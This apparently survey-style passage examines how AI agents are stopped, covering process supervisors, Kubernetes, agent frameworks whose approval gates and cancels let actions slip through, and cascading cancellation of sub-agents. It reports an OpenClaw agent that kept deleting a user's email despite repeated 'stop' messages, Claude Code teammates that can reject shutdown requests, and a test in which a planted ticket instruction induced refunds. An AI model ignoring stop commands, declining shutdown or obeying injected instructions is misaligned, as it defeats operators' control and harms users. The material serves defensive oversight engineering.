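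Erlang supervisors can supervise other supervisors. A child supervisor's default shutdown value is `infinity`, because it needs time to stop its own children. If a developer allows it only five seconds, and it has three workers that each take four seconds to stop, one after another, its parent will kill it before it finishes. By then, the child supervisor may have removed its link to a worker that is still cleaning up, and if that worker hangs, nothing is left to kill it. A deadline that seems stricter can therefore leave an orphan, which is work that continues after the parent that started it has ended.

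The supervisor also decides whether to restart a child that ends on its own. It always restarts a "permanent" child, restarts a "transient" one only after an abnormal end, and never restarts a "temporary" one. If an operator kills a permanent payment agent directly, the supervisor will start a new one, so the operator should stop the agent through the supervisor instead.

A restart limit prevents endless rapid crashes. Suppose a supervisor allows at most three restarts in any ten seconds, and a faulty payment agent orders the $240 refund again each time it starts, then crashes a second later. The supervisor restarts the agent after each of the first three crashes. The fourth crash would require a fourth restart within ten seconds, so the supervisor stops its remaining children and then itself. By then the agent has ordered four refunds, totaling $960.

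If the agent crashes every four seconds, though, no ten-second window contains more than three crashes, so the supervisor restarts it 900 times an hour without exceeding the limit.

A second supervisor above the first makes the fast case worse. The first supervisor shuts down about every four seconds, and the second restarts it. If the second allows three restarts in any minute, the first runs four times, and the agent starts four times in each run. That makes 16 starts and $3,840 in refunds before the second supervisor shuts down. If the second has the same limit as the first, three restarts in any ten seconds, it never exceeds that limit, because the first never fails four times within ten seconds. The agent then orders a refund every second until someone intervenes. The limits are meant to contain crash loops and don't count refunds.

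Inside one Erlang runtime, a supervisor can guarantee that each child gets a set time to finish, that the children stop in order, and that any child that overruns is killed. The supervisor also waits for the runtime to confirm that each child has ended. The guarantee is weaker for anything outside Erlang code. If an agent has launched a program in another language, the runtime only closes that program's input, and the program may keep running. Between machines, a lost network connection also produces an exit signal, with the reason "noconnection", so the signal can arrive while the remote process is still alive.

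### Kubernetes: deletion across many machines

Kubernetes manages a cluster, a set of machines called nodes. Programs run in containers, which are isolated environments that include the files the programs need. One or more containers on the same node form a pod. Each node has a local manager called the kubelet. The API server holds the cluster's central record, which has an entry for every pod.

A pod is in one of five phases: Pending, Running, Succeeded, Failed or Unknown. Operators see the word "Terminating" when they delete a pod, but Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes it as a display value for human readers, not a phase. A pod counts as Running even if its only container has crashed and is restarting. Failed is supposed to mean that every container has ended and at least one ended in failure, but Kubernetes also marks pods as Failed when their node loses contact with the cluster, even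 though nobody has observed the containers ending.

An ordinary deletion of the payment agent's pod goes like this:

1. The operator requests deletion. The API server records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away, and the pod's display changes to "Terminating".
2. The kubelet runs the pre-stop hook, if the developer has supplied one. This is a command for tidying up, such as closing open sessions.
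3. The kubelet has SIGTERM sent to the first process in each container.
4. At the deadline, any process still running in the pod receives SIGKILL.
5. The kubelet marks the pod Succeeded or Failed, and the API server removes its entry.

The hook and the program share the 30 seconds. If the hook takes 25 seconds, the payment agent has five left to respond to SIGTERM. If the hook is still running at the deadline, the kubelet extends the deadline once, by two seconds. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the shutdown starts over with the full grace period, so a restart after 20 seconds could turn a 30-second limit into 50 seconds.

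The third step often goes wrong because SIGTERM goes only to a container's first process. If that process is a small script that launches the agent and doesn't pass signals on, the agent never receives SIGTERM and keeps working normally until SIGKILL ends it. The pod disappears on time either way, so a test that checks only for that would not detect the fault.

Some pods have helper containers, called sidecars, that keep logs or handle network traffic. Kubernetes stops these after the main containers, in the reverse of the order the developer listed them, for much the same reason that an Erlang supervisor stops its processes in reverse. A logging sidecar can therefore record the agent's last actions, unless the agent uses up the whole grace period.

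In a forced deletion, the API server removes the pod's entry immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the processes have ended. If the node is healthy, its kubelet will usually kill them soon afterwards, but Kubernetes warns that they may otherwise run indefinitely. The option exists because a node that has burned out will never send a confirmation, and without an override its pods would keep their names forever.

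Forced deletion is dangerous because a dead node and an unreachable one look the same from the API server. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains the consequence for a StatefulSet, a group of pods with fixed names in which no two running pods should share a name. Suppose a network fault cuts the payment agent's node off from the API server but not from the internet. The operator sees a pod stuck in "Terminating" and forces its deletion. This frees the name, and Kubernetes starts a replacement on another node. Two payment agents now have the same identity, and both can reach the payment provider. If both were handling the coat complaint, the customer could get $480.

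An operator who forces the deletion in effect asserts that the old pod will never contact the others in its group again, but Kubernetes cannot check this. The project recommends waiting until the connection returns and the kubelet finishes the deletion. If someone has confirmed that the machine is dead, for example because it has no power, an administrator can delete the node's entry instead. Both take time, and the shop has no payment agent in the meantime. Much of the danger would go away if the payment provider checked for orders from the older copy and rejected them, and fencing tokens and leases are ways to build such a check.

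Two copies can also overlap during a normal deletion. Pods that don't need fixed identities usually belong to a ReplicaSet, which keeps a chosen number of them running. A ReplicaSet stops counting a pod as soon as it begins to shut down, so a replacement may start while the old agent still has most of its 30 seconds left. To stop the payment agent entirely, an operator has to reduce the chosen number to zero, because the ReplicaSet would replace a deleted pod.

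Kubernetes guarantees that, in a graceful deletion, it keeps the pod's entry until the node confirms that the pod's processes have ended or someone removes the node. It does not guarantee this for a forced deletion, or a fixed time limit for either kind of deletion.

### Ask, wait, then force

All three systems use the same sequence, although they use different signals and time limits.

| System | Request | Default wait | Force | Evidence of the end |
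|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with systemd | SIGTERM | 90 seconds | SIGKILL | no live process in the control group |
| Erlang supervisor | exit signal "shutdown" | 5 seconds per worker | exit signal "kill" | the runtime notifies the supervisor |
| Kubernetes | pre-stop hook, then SIGTERM | 30 seconds for both | SIGKILL | the kubelet confirms to the API server |

The request comes first because only the program can identify what it has left unfinished. The wait needs a limit because the program itself may have failed. The forced stop has to come from a kernel or runtime that doesn't depend on the program's cooperation. An agent runtime that only requests a stop relies entirely on the agent's code to comply. Forcing a stop without first making a request and waiting will regularly leave refunds in an unknown state.

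Choosing how long to wait is harder for agents than for most programs. If the payment provider can take eight seconds to answer, Erlang, which waits five seconds by default, would often kill the agent before it learns whether the refund went through. But a longer wait gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. One that orders a refund every two seconds could order 15 more during Kubernetes's 30-second wait. Operators can avoid much of this conflict by cutting off the agent's access to the provider before giving it time to clean up. None of the three systems does this by default, because they were designed for programs that operators largely trust.

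None of them covers requests that have already gone to other machines, either. When the payment agent sends its refund order, the data first passes to the kernel, which transmits it over the network. If SIGKILL then stops the agent, the kernel normally still sends whatever data it has already received, so the order can leave the machine after the agent has died. The provider then receives a complete, valid order and has no reason to reject it, so $240 goes to the customer even though the control group is empty, the supervisor has received its exit notice and the kubelet has confirmed the termination.

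### Quine: agents as Unix processes

Quine, which Ke released in March 2026, tests how far agents resemble ordinary programs by running each agent as a separate Unix process. The process ID is the agent's identity, the command line contains its assignment, and the exit code indicates the outcome. Standard Linux tools can therefore limit, pause or kill an agent without help from a framework.

In one demonstration, Ke gave an agent only eight turns to search 1,000 files. The agent started ten child agents, some of which started their own, for a total of 36 sessions at three levels. In another, agents read texts too long for the model to take in at once. An agent that neared the limit saved its notes and used exec to replace itself with a fresh copy, which kept the same process ID. One agent did this nine times in a single run, and an operator could still have killed it afterward using its original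 process ID.

Ke presents these runs as proof that the design works in practice, but none of them tested stopping an agent. An obvious experiment would be to kill the top agent halfway through the file search. Ke lists child processes among the resources that an exit releases if the parent isn't waiting for them. But Linux lets running children outlive their parent, so the other 35 sessions could continue searching. To prevent this, someone would have to place the whole tree in a control group before it started. This is easy with Quine because its agents are ordinary processes. The "populated" flag would show when all 36 had ended. Agents that share one process can't be protected individually in this way.

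Unlike most programs, the agents in Quine can run any shell command, including setsid, which lets a process leave its process group, and kill, which signals other processes. Linux generally lets processes under the same user account signal one another, so a lookup agent could mistakenly kill the payment agent in the middle of a refund, or kill the program that handles the stop button. Running the agents under separate accounts or in separate containers would prevent this, but the operator would have to set up and maintain those boundaries for every sub-agent the agents create.

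The exit code is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in Quine the model chooses it. A 0 means only that the model assessed the job as successful. When a signal kills a process, the kernel reports that regardless of the model's assessment.

Ke acknowledges that Unix can end a process but cannot generally reverse its changes to files or recall the messages it sent, and leaves agents that span several machines to future work. Sharma and Shah object that treating an agent as a process is "workable but incomplete", because an agent's identity can persist while its process restarts or moves to another machine. The email agent might ask the customer for a photograph of the doorstep, then have its state saved and its process exit until a reply arrives. If the reply takes three days, an operator would find no process to signal and no pod to delete during that time. To stop the agent, the operator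 has to find its saved state and whatever will restart it when the customer answers.

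## Do agent frameworks stop when they are told to?

A developer who builds the refund desk on an agent framework may never send a SIGTERM, because the framework has its own controls: a cancel command, a timeout and an approval gate, which pauses a run until a person accepts or rejects an action. In July 2026 Khan, an independent researcher, published tests of these controls in six open-source frameworks. Each framework let through at least one action that an operator would probably have expected the control to stop.

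### Four expectations and six frameworks

Khan turned the operator's expectations into four clauses:

- Approval: none of the run's gated effects happens between the pause and the person's decision.
- Rejection: a rejected effect never happens.
- Resume: each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and continues.
- Cancel or timeout: once the caller has learned that the run stopped, no further effect of the run happens.

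An effect counts as having happened once it passes its commit point. The four clauses only forbid things, so a run that leaves a customer's refund waiting for approval forever satisfies them all.

No vendor guarantees these clauses in a formal specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from vendors' documentation. LangGraph's guide, for instance, describes pausing "graph execution", which seems to mean the whole run, and in its examples emails and other tool calls wait until the pause ends. Khan found no framework documentation warning that other actions continue during a pause. The tests therefore measure the mismatch between what the controls seem to do and what they actually do, and some of this behaviour may be deliberate.

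Khan replaced the AI model in the test programs with ordinary functions that always do the same thing, because a model might choose different actions each time. Each "effect" is a line added to a log at the point where a real tool would send the email or capture the payment. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. The tests can show that a framework permits a failure, but not how often the failure occurs in use.

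| Framework and version | Action beside an approval gate | Action before a pause, once the run resumes | Blocking action after a cancel | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | happens during the pause | happens twice | still happens | still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | happens during the pause | happens once | still happens | stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | happens during the pause | happens once | still happens | still happens |
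| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | happens during the pause | happens once | still happens | stopped, or the SDK refuses the setting |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | has no gate before actions | not tested | still happens | happens before the caller hears of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (Node) | happens during the pause | happens twice | still happens, even if the code doesn't block | still happens |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Khan doesn't count this as an approval gate failing, because CrewAI has no such gate.

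### Actions beside an approval gate

LangGraph treats a workflow as a graph of nodes and runs it in rounds called supersteps. In each round, it runs every ready node in parallel and waits for all of them before starting the next round. An approval gate pauses only its own node, so the others in that round keep running.

At the refund desk, the payment node might be waiting for an operator to approve a $240 refund while the email node, in the same round, tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise of it. A faster decision wouldn't prevent this, because LangGraph doesn't return control to the program that can deliver the decision until the round ends. In one demonstration, Khan replaced the log entry with a real web request, which reached a local server before the scripted rejection arrived.

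To check whether the failure was limited to hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one approval gate and one to three effects. All 577 effects that shared a round with the gate happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 effects after the gate on its own path.

The last figure shows that an action placed behind the gate always waited in this experiment, as Khan's operator expects when requiring approval before a refund. The problem is therefore limited to operators who believe that a pause holds the entire run, and developers who put the approval step and the action it should guard on parallel branches. At the refund desk, moving the email node behind the gate would fix it.

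The other frameworks with approval gates schedule work differently. LlamaIndex passes events between steps, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several branches at once, and OpenAI's SDK runs several tool calls from one model reply. All of them let the neighbouring action run. Khan leaves open whether the cause is a common design habit or shared programming libraries.

### Actions repeated on resume

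When a paused LangGraph run resumes, the node that paused restarts from its first line. Suppose one node orders the $240 refund and then asks the operator to approve a $20 goodwill voucher. When the operator approves the voucher, the node restarts and orders the refund again, so the customer receives $480 and a voucher. LangGraph's documentation warns that nodes restart. The JavaScript version behaves the same way.

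The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid repeating the refund by storing finished results in the data they use to resume, and LlamaIndex restores its record of completed steps. LangGraph developers can avoid the repeat by giving the refund its own node. In the random workflows, where effects and gates had separate nodes, the gate's node restarted after each of the 1,000 pauses, but every completed effect happened exactly once. A payment provider that recognises repeated orders would also limit the damage.

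A related fault, which Khan reported to LangGraph's developers, appears only after a crash. With one durability setting, the runtime saves a finished node's results and the next checkpoint through a shared pool of threads, in no fixed order. If the machine crashes between the two saves, the restarted run may or may not repeat the node, depending on the machine. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect on different operating systems. A team that tests recovery only on its own laptops could easily miss the fault.

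### Why a cancel works in Python and fails in Node

Python's asyncio library lets one thread switch among many tasks. An asynchronous function gives up control whenever it has to wait, for example for a reply from the order database. If someone cancels the task during that wait, asyncio raises an error inside the function. Unless the code catches the error and continues, the function ends there, before it can order the refund on the next line. Khan tested such functions in LangGraph, the Microsoft framework and the OpenAI SDK, and all three cancelled them cleanly.

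Many tools instead use blocking functions, which occupy a thread until they finish. A framework usually runs these in a separate worker thread so they don't hold up everything else. Cancelling the run then ends the task that was waiting for the thread, but the thread itself continues, for the same reasons that Java abandoned Thread.stop. The caller sees a cancelled run, but the orphaned thread still issues the refund a moment later. This happened in all five Python frameworks. A developer who replaces an asynchronous payment library with a blocking one could therefore break the stop button without changing the button's code.

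Node runs JavaScript on servers. An asynchronous JavaScript function returns a promise, a placeholder for a result that will arrive later, and JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise. The standard substitute is AbortSignal, a flag that the function can check. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort, but the function didn't check the flag and continued to its next line. The same logic that stopped in Python completed its effect in Node. A developer can check the flag just before ordering a refund, which shortens the period in which an abort can be missed but can't recall an order already sent.

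### Deadlines that pass without stopping anything

The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan wrapped them in general-purpose code that set a deadline. The caller received a timeout error, but the effect still happened afterwards. Khan calls this a "timeout zombie", although the code is still running, unlike a Linux zombie.

CrewAI has its own timeout, but it reports the timeout only after the work has finished. A caller with a ten-second limit could wait a minute and then get a timeout error for a refund that went through. Callers usually take a timeout error to mean the request failed, so they will try the refund again.

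OpenAI's SDK stops asynchronous tools at the deadline and rejects any configuration that sets a timeout on a blocking tool. Developers lose that feature, but they learn about the limitation before any customer does. The results for OpenAI's SDK and LlamaIndex show that a framework can avoid late effects after a timeout.

Khan ranks the approval failure as the most severe of the four kinds of failure, since it defeats the purpose of asking a person. Late effects after a cancel or timeout usually involve a single action that was already in progress.

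### Temporal removes one failure out of four

To address such problems, developers often suggest moving agents onto a durable-execution engine, which records each finished step so that a workflow can survive crashes. Khan ran equivalent tests on Temporal, the engine they suggest most often.

Temporal calls each outside action an activity and stores its result in a journal. After a restart, it runs the workflow's code again from the beginning but takes the results of finished activities from the journal instead of repeating them. Khan let an activity finish, paused the workflow for approval, shut down the worker, gave the approval, and started a new worker that had to replay the entire history. The activity's effect happened only once. Khan had switched off Temporal's automatic retries, so the test doesn't show whether an effect can happen twice when Temporal retries an activity after an error.

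The other failures remained:

- An activity running beside an approval wait took effect before any decision. Temporal's documentation never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't call this a broken expectation.
- A running activity learns that someone has cancelled it only when it sends a heartbeat. An activity without heartbeats took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same activity with heartbeats stopped in time.
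- An activity that outlived its deadline still took effect, and Temporal's own log recorded the completion.

At the refund desk, Temporal would prevent the second $240 refund after a resume. The shop would still have to make sure the confirmation email is sent only after approval, and add heartbeats to every slow activity.

### How often do models set off the approval failure?

The approval failure can occur only when the agent requests several actions at once. Khan gave models from five families ten tasks, 100 times each. Every task came with one risky tool and two read-only tools, and Khan counted how often a model requested the risky action in the same reply as a lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none.

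These averages combine tasks with very different rates. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 attempts at one clean-up task and never in a transfer task. Claude combined them in 34 of 100 attempts at the transfer task and never in the clean-up task. The rate also varied with the service used to reach the model. Llama's rate was close to zero when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, which relays requests to many models, and 8% through a direct provider. Measuring one model on one task through one service therefore reveals little about other combinations.

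Khan then connected live models to LangGraph for the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, with 300 runs for each of four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an effect happened during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. It happened every time a model combined the calls. When the GPT-4o runs were repeated on other frameworks, an effect happened during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

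The 18% figure comes from tasks Khan chose because they produce the combination, so it does not estimate how often approvals fail in general. The result also depends on the layout of Khan's graph, which put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on another. In the model's reply, the risky action is the call that needs approval, and the calls beside it only read data. If the approval pause guarded the risky action directly, only the lookups would run during the pause, and they would do no harm. The experiment confirms that real models can trigger the fault in a graph laid out this way, but it does not show that developers commonly use this layout.

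Evidence from tasks that Khan didn't write suggests that the everyday rate is low. In 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Neither model added a lookup to any of the 71 replies that included a consequential change. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 such replies, while Claude never did. Requesting changes together is more dangerous than adding a lookup to a change, because holding one change for approval doesn't hold the other.

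Models are likely to request several changes at once in some tasks. Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing a confirmation is a similar task. In τ-bench, the reference solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

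An attacker can also cause the combination. Khan planted an instruction in a customer's support ticket to issue a refund, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. The refund desk reads complaints from strangers, so its risk depends on attackers as well as honest users. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and replacing it with a newer model could raise or lower the rate even if the framework stayed the same.

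### Public reports and the developers' response

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of the same kinds of failure in other people's work. Six concern actions or steps repeated on resume, five concern parallel approvals, and two concern cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex user found that a handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out, which matches the result of Khan's own test.

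These thirteen reports can't establish a failure rate because nobody knows the total number of runs. Most come from LangGraph, which has the largest issue tracker, and operators who don't notice a late effect won't report it. The five reports about parallel approvals describe LangGraph failing to track which answer belonged to which pause. None describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding, so the failure that Khan ranks as most serious has laboratory evidence but no confirmed case from the field.

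By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had closed three bugs in parallel approvals and merged a partial fix for interrupted nodes. An issue that one maintainer had opened about nodes with two pending approvals was still open as a proposed improvement. Khan reads that issue as a sign that the maintainers intend a pause to hold everything, but the evidence is weak because the issue is about matching answers to pauses and doesn't cover neighbouring actions. For the crash fault, developers had proposed three code changes that would fix the order of the two saves.

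Khan is the paper's only author and also built the remedy it proposes, a gate outside the framework that every effect must pass through. But a team that doubts the results can run the test programs against its own version of a framework without a paid model account. It would have to do so anyway for a safety case, because any update could change a result and LangGraph is the only framework Khan checked across two releases. The paper doesn't cover closed hosted platforms, because outsiders can't place test code inside their runtimes. Customers of these platforms have no comparable measurements and must rely largely on the vendor's documentation.

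### Stop controls in finished products

Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Watsonx and n8n are also among six business platforms whose agents can start from an event, such as an incoming email, and work without anyone involved. An agent on either platform might start at night when nobody is watching, and the business would have no published instructions for stopping it.

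The researchers found that once a user sends a request to the browser agents Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, it is hard to intervene before the agent finishes. These findings are based on public information up to the end of 2025. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments, so they may have missed a working stop button.

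Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent did not stop when she told it to, though it had behaved well on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, which give the times, and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m., while the agent was deleting emails, she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

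Press reports of the case, including those from Tom's Hardware, Fortune (2026) and Futurism's *Safety Last*, draw on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The messages are well documented, but the claim that compaction removed her instruction rests mainly on her explanation.

That explanation covers why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why three messages sent after the deletions began failed to stop it. This may be partly because of how OpenClaw recognises a stop command. Certain phrases, sent alone, abort a run without waiting for the model to respond. According to its release notes, test version 2026.2.24, released within days of the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). Earlier versions presumably passed both to the model as ordinary conversation.

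OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's commands, so the same messages should abort a run today. But the match has to be exact, and a frightened user could easily type something that isn't on the list, such as "Stop deleting my email".

According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the current default is to hold an ordinary message until the agent's current tool calls finish, then pass it to the model before its next reply. If the same rule applied in February and the agent had put its loop inside a single command, Yue's messages would have waited while that command worked through the inbox. Users can instead choose a setting that aborts the run when any new message arrives.

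Stopping background processes takes a separate step. OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to kill any it has started, which again depends on the model's compliance.

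## What happens to sub-agents and delegated work when the parent stops?

Like background processes, an orchestrator's sub-agents can keep running after a run is stopped. So can a job that a sub-agent has passed to an agent at another company. Cascading cancellation means passing one stop request from a parent to all the work below it.

### How a stop reaches the sub-agents

The simplest method is a shared cancellation token, a flag that the orchestrator passes to every piece of work it starts. The stop button sets the flag once, and each piece of work should check the flag and end when it is set. JavaScript's AbortSignal works this way. The flag has no effect on code that never receives or checks it, such as the blocking threads in Khan's tests. It also exists only in one program's memory, so a sub-agent on another machine needs a separate message. Since the work doesn't have to reply, the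 orchestrator can't tell from the flag whether any of it has stopped.

Structured concurrency provides that reply. The orchestrator opens a scope, starts its sub-agents inside it, and can't close the scope until they have all ended. Cancelling the scope also cancels everything inside it. Temporal, for example, automatically cancels a child workflow when someone cancels the scope that contains it. If one sub-agent hangs, the scope stays open and the operator sees a stop that never finishes. This is inconvenient, but it correctly shows that a sub-agent has not ended.

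Remote work can still continue after the scope closes. If the payment agent runs on another machine, the scope may contain only a local function that waits for its reply. Cancelling the scope stops that function, but the payment agent keeps running. The scope also disappears if the orchestrator's process crashes.

Such a crash does not erase a register, which is a stored list of every process, sub-agent, scheduled job and outside task that a run has started. The stop button sends a stop request to each entry on the list. But an agent with shell access can start a program that never gets onto the list. The runtime should also record each agent before starting it. If it starts the payment agent and crashes before recording it, nobody will know to stop that agent. When the agent is recorded first, the worst result is an entry for an agent that never started, which wastes one stop request.

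### How Nelson dealt with orphans in 1981

Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, studied programs that run a procedure on another machine and wait for the answer, much as an orchestrator waits for a sub-agent. If the calling machine crashes, the other machine keeps working for a caller that no longer exists. Nelson referred to such a call as an orphan and designed several ways to get rid of it. He argued for the merits of these designs but didn't implement or test them.

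Extermination finds and kills orphaned work. Each machine keeps a list of the machines it has called and a list of the machines that have called it, both in storage that survives a crash. When a machine restarts after a crash, it tells every machine on the first list to kill the work it had requested. Those machines pass the order on to any machines they had called for that work, and so on down the tree of calls. A program can also start an extermination to abandon a single call.

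The method adds almost no overhead in normal operation, because a machine usually updates its lists only the first time it deals with another machine. It must add the new machine before sending the call. Old entries can stay, since they only slow down recovery. The equivalent for agents is a register of started work, where each item is recorded before the work begins.

Extermination fails when a machine on the list is down or unreachable, because the recovering machine can't confirm the kill and may wait forever. If two machines that have called each other restart at once, each may wait for the other, and then neither finishes. To prevent this, Nelson's algorithm sends along a list of the machines already recovering, and a machine that is on that list goes no further. Agents that hand work back and forth need similar protection, or a stop request could circulate among them endlessly.

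Expiration requires no contact at all. Every call carries a deadline, any work it starts inherits the deadline, and each machine kills whatever has passed it. A caller that can't reach a machine waits for:

`2 × time limit + largest difference between clocks`

With a five-minute limit and clocks that agree to within a second, the wait is ten minutes and one second. The limit counts twice because a call may have just received its full five minutes, and each machine checks for expired work only every five minutes.

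This would help an operator whose payment agent runs on a Kubernetes node that might be dead or just unreachable. After ten minutes and one second, the operator could conclude that the old agent had ended, even if the network were still down. The conclusion depends on the node keeping time and enforcing the deadline.

A deadline also ends legitimate work that runs past it, and an agent's job may last seconds or days. Nelson describes a refinement by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, in which a process whose time has run out requests more from its parent. The parent sends a request to its own parent, and so on up to the original caller. If any of them has crashed, the work ends. Sub-agents that had to renew every minute would keep running for little more than a minute after their orchestrator stopped.

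Nelson's remaining method, reincarnation, is for orphans that a machine can't exterminate. The machine declares a new epoch and includes its number, which is higher than the last, in all later messages. Any machine that receives the higher number stops all the work it is doing for other machines, adopts the number and rejects messages from earlier epochs. In a gentler version, each machine checks whether the parent of each task is still running and stops only the orphans.

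In one of Nelson's examples, eight machines have eleven calls in progress when one machine crashes and stays down. Ordinary reincarnation kills all eleven calls, five of them needlessly. Gentle reincarnation spares those five, but every machine must still check its callers, and a large system could have millions of machines. Nelson preferred expiration for that reason.

Applied to agents, ordinary reincarnation has the same limitation as the business platforms on which an operator can stop one agent only by stopping them all. It also lets an orphan keep running until its machine receives the new epoch. Until then, a payment agent cut off from the rest of the desk could order refunds, and the payment provider would accept them unless it also checked the epoch.

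### Terminate, request or abandon

In Nelson's work, callers wait for answers, so orphans come from crashes and abandoned calls. An orchestrator can also finish normally while a sub-agent is still working, and someone then has to decide what happens to the sub-agent.

Temporal leaves this to the developer. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* gives three options for a child workflow whose parent closes:

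- Terminate, the default, ends the child by force.
- Request cancel sends the child a cancellation request.
- Abandon leaves the child running.

AWS offers the same choices for its workflows when a parent times out or someone terminates it. A cancel request in AWS only adds an event to the child's history, and the child's code determines how it responds.

Temporal applies the parent close policy regardless of why the parent closed, according to a reply in the forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy*. The default can therefore do damage even when nothing has failed. If the orchestrator completes without waiting for the email agent, Temporal terminates the email agent, perhaps halfway through its work. A cancel request would be better for the payment agent, because it gives the agent time to record the provider's answer.

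Abandoning a child deliberately leaves it running as an orphan after its parent stops. This is reasonable for work that should outlast the parent, such as archiving the complaint, but a stop button that relies on the policy won't stop that work. Developers set the policy separately for each child, so a safety case would have to list every child's setting. The policy also applies only to child workflows, so it won't stop a job that the email agent has sent to another company.

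### A teammate that can decline

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, to end a teammate's session, the lead sends it a shutdown request. The teammate can approve the request and exit, or reject it with an explanation.

It makes sense to let a teammate reject a request to stop, because a teammate halfway through changing a set of files may be the only one able to report that stopping now would leave them broken. But a model makes this decision, and an operator may want to stop a teammate because its model is making bad decisions. Anthropic gives no deadline after which a rejected request becomes a forced stop, so the user has to stop the teammate directly. When the team runs inside one terminal, the user can do this by selecting the teammate and pressing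 "x".

A shutdown request can also fail before the teammate considers it. When a user types "ask the researcher to shut down", the lead has to send the request to the teammate. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews all messages between agents, including shutdown requests, and can block them from arriving. If the request arrives and the teammate accepts it, the teammate still finishes its current model request or tool call before shutting down.

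Other parts of the design limit how far work can spread. Teammates can't create teams of their own. When they share the lead's process, Claude Code doesn't let them run sub-agents in the background, because that work couldn't continue after the process ends. This comes close to a structured scope. If each teammate has its own pane instead, the program that manages the panes may keep a session open after the lead has ended, and the user has to find and kill it by hand.

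Idle teammates disappear from the displayed list thirty seconds after the whole team falls idle, but they are still running and will act on any message they receive. Claude Code also restores a stopped teammate, along with any saved conversation, if the lead sends it a message in the same session.

### Deepest agent first

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon runtime in which a shared ledger with permanent entries records which agents exist and the parent of each. When a parent retires, the runtime retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, without requiring their consent. It deletes each agent's working directory and its grant, which is the record of what the agent may do, so nothing can run as that agent again.

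A sleeping agent in L3M is only a set of stored records, so the runtime can retire an agent that has no process, such as an email agent that has been waiting three days for a customer's photograph.

If a bottom-up shutdown is interrupted, every remaining agent still has a parent, so the operator can find it. But the orchestrator stops last, so it might start a new payment agent after the old one has gone. An Erlang supervisor would avoid this if it started the orchestrator last, because it stops its children in the reverse of the order it started them. A runtime could get both advantages by first blocking every agent in the tree from starting new work, then removing them from the bottom up.

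L3M also has an expiration mechanism that doesn't depend on clocks. A parent can lend a child a budget of model calls, and an orphan that uses up its budget can't call the model again. But agents can write programs that repeat a task without calling the model, so an orphan with one call left could still start a long job.

Eisenach and colleagues support their main guarantees with computer-checked proofs, including a proof that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. None of the seven guarantees they put first concerns retirement, so a safety case that relied on the shutdown order would need its own tests.

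### When the work is at another company

Suppose the customer with the coat writes in Portuguese. The email agent hands the refund confirmation over A2A to a translation company's agent to translate and send to the customer, and then the operator presses stop.

- The operator can stop the shop's own four agents, its resending service, its outgoing mail and the hourly job that reopens complaints.
- The operator can ask the translation company's agent to cancel the task, and can ask the company's staff whether the email has gone out.
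- The operator can't see whether that agent has passed the text to another agent, whether every worker behind it has stopped, or whether the email is waiting in the company's own queue.

The cancel request can fail if the operator shuts things down in the wrong order. The shop needs a task's identifier to cancel an A2A task. If the email agent holds the identifier only in memory and the operator kills the agent first, the shop cannot identify the task to cancel. If the operator withdraws the email agent's credential first, the translation company may refuse the request because it no longer recognises the sender. The runtime should therefore save the identifier as soon as the task exists, and the stop button needs its own permission to cancel the task.

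The shop could also attach a deadline to the job, such as "do not send after 10:15". This applies Nelson's expiration across a company boundary. The deadline works even if nobody answers the cancel request, but only if the translation company enforces it.

It is better for the other company to return the translation and for the shop's own email agent to send it. The email's commit point then stays inside the shop. If the translation is orphaned, the shop may pay for a text it doesn't need, but the customer doesn't receive a false promise of $240.

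### Work that starts when an agent stops

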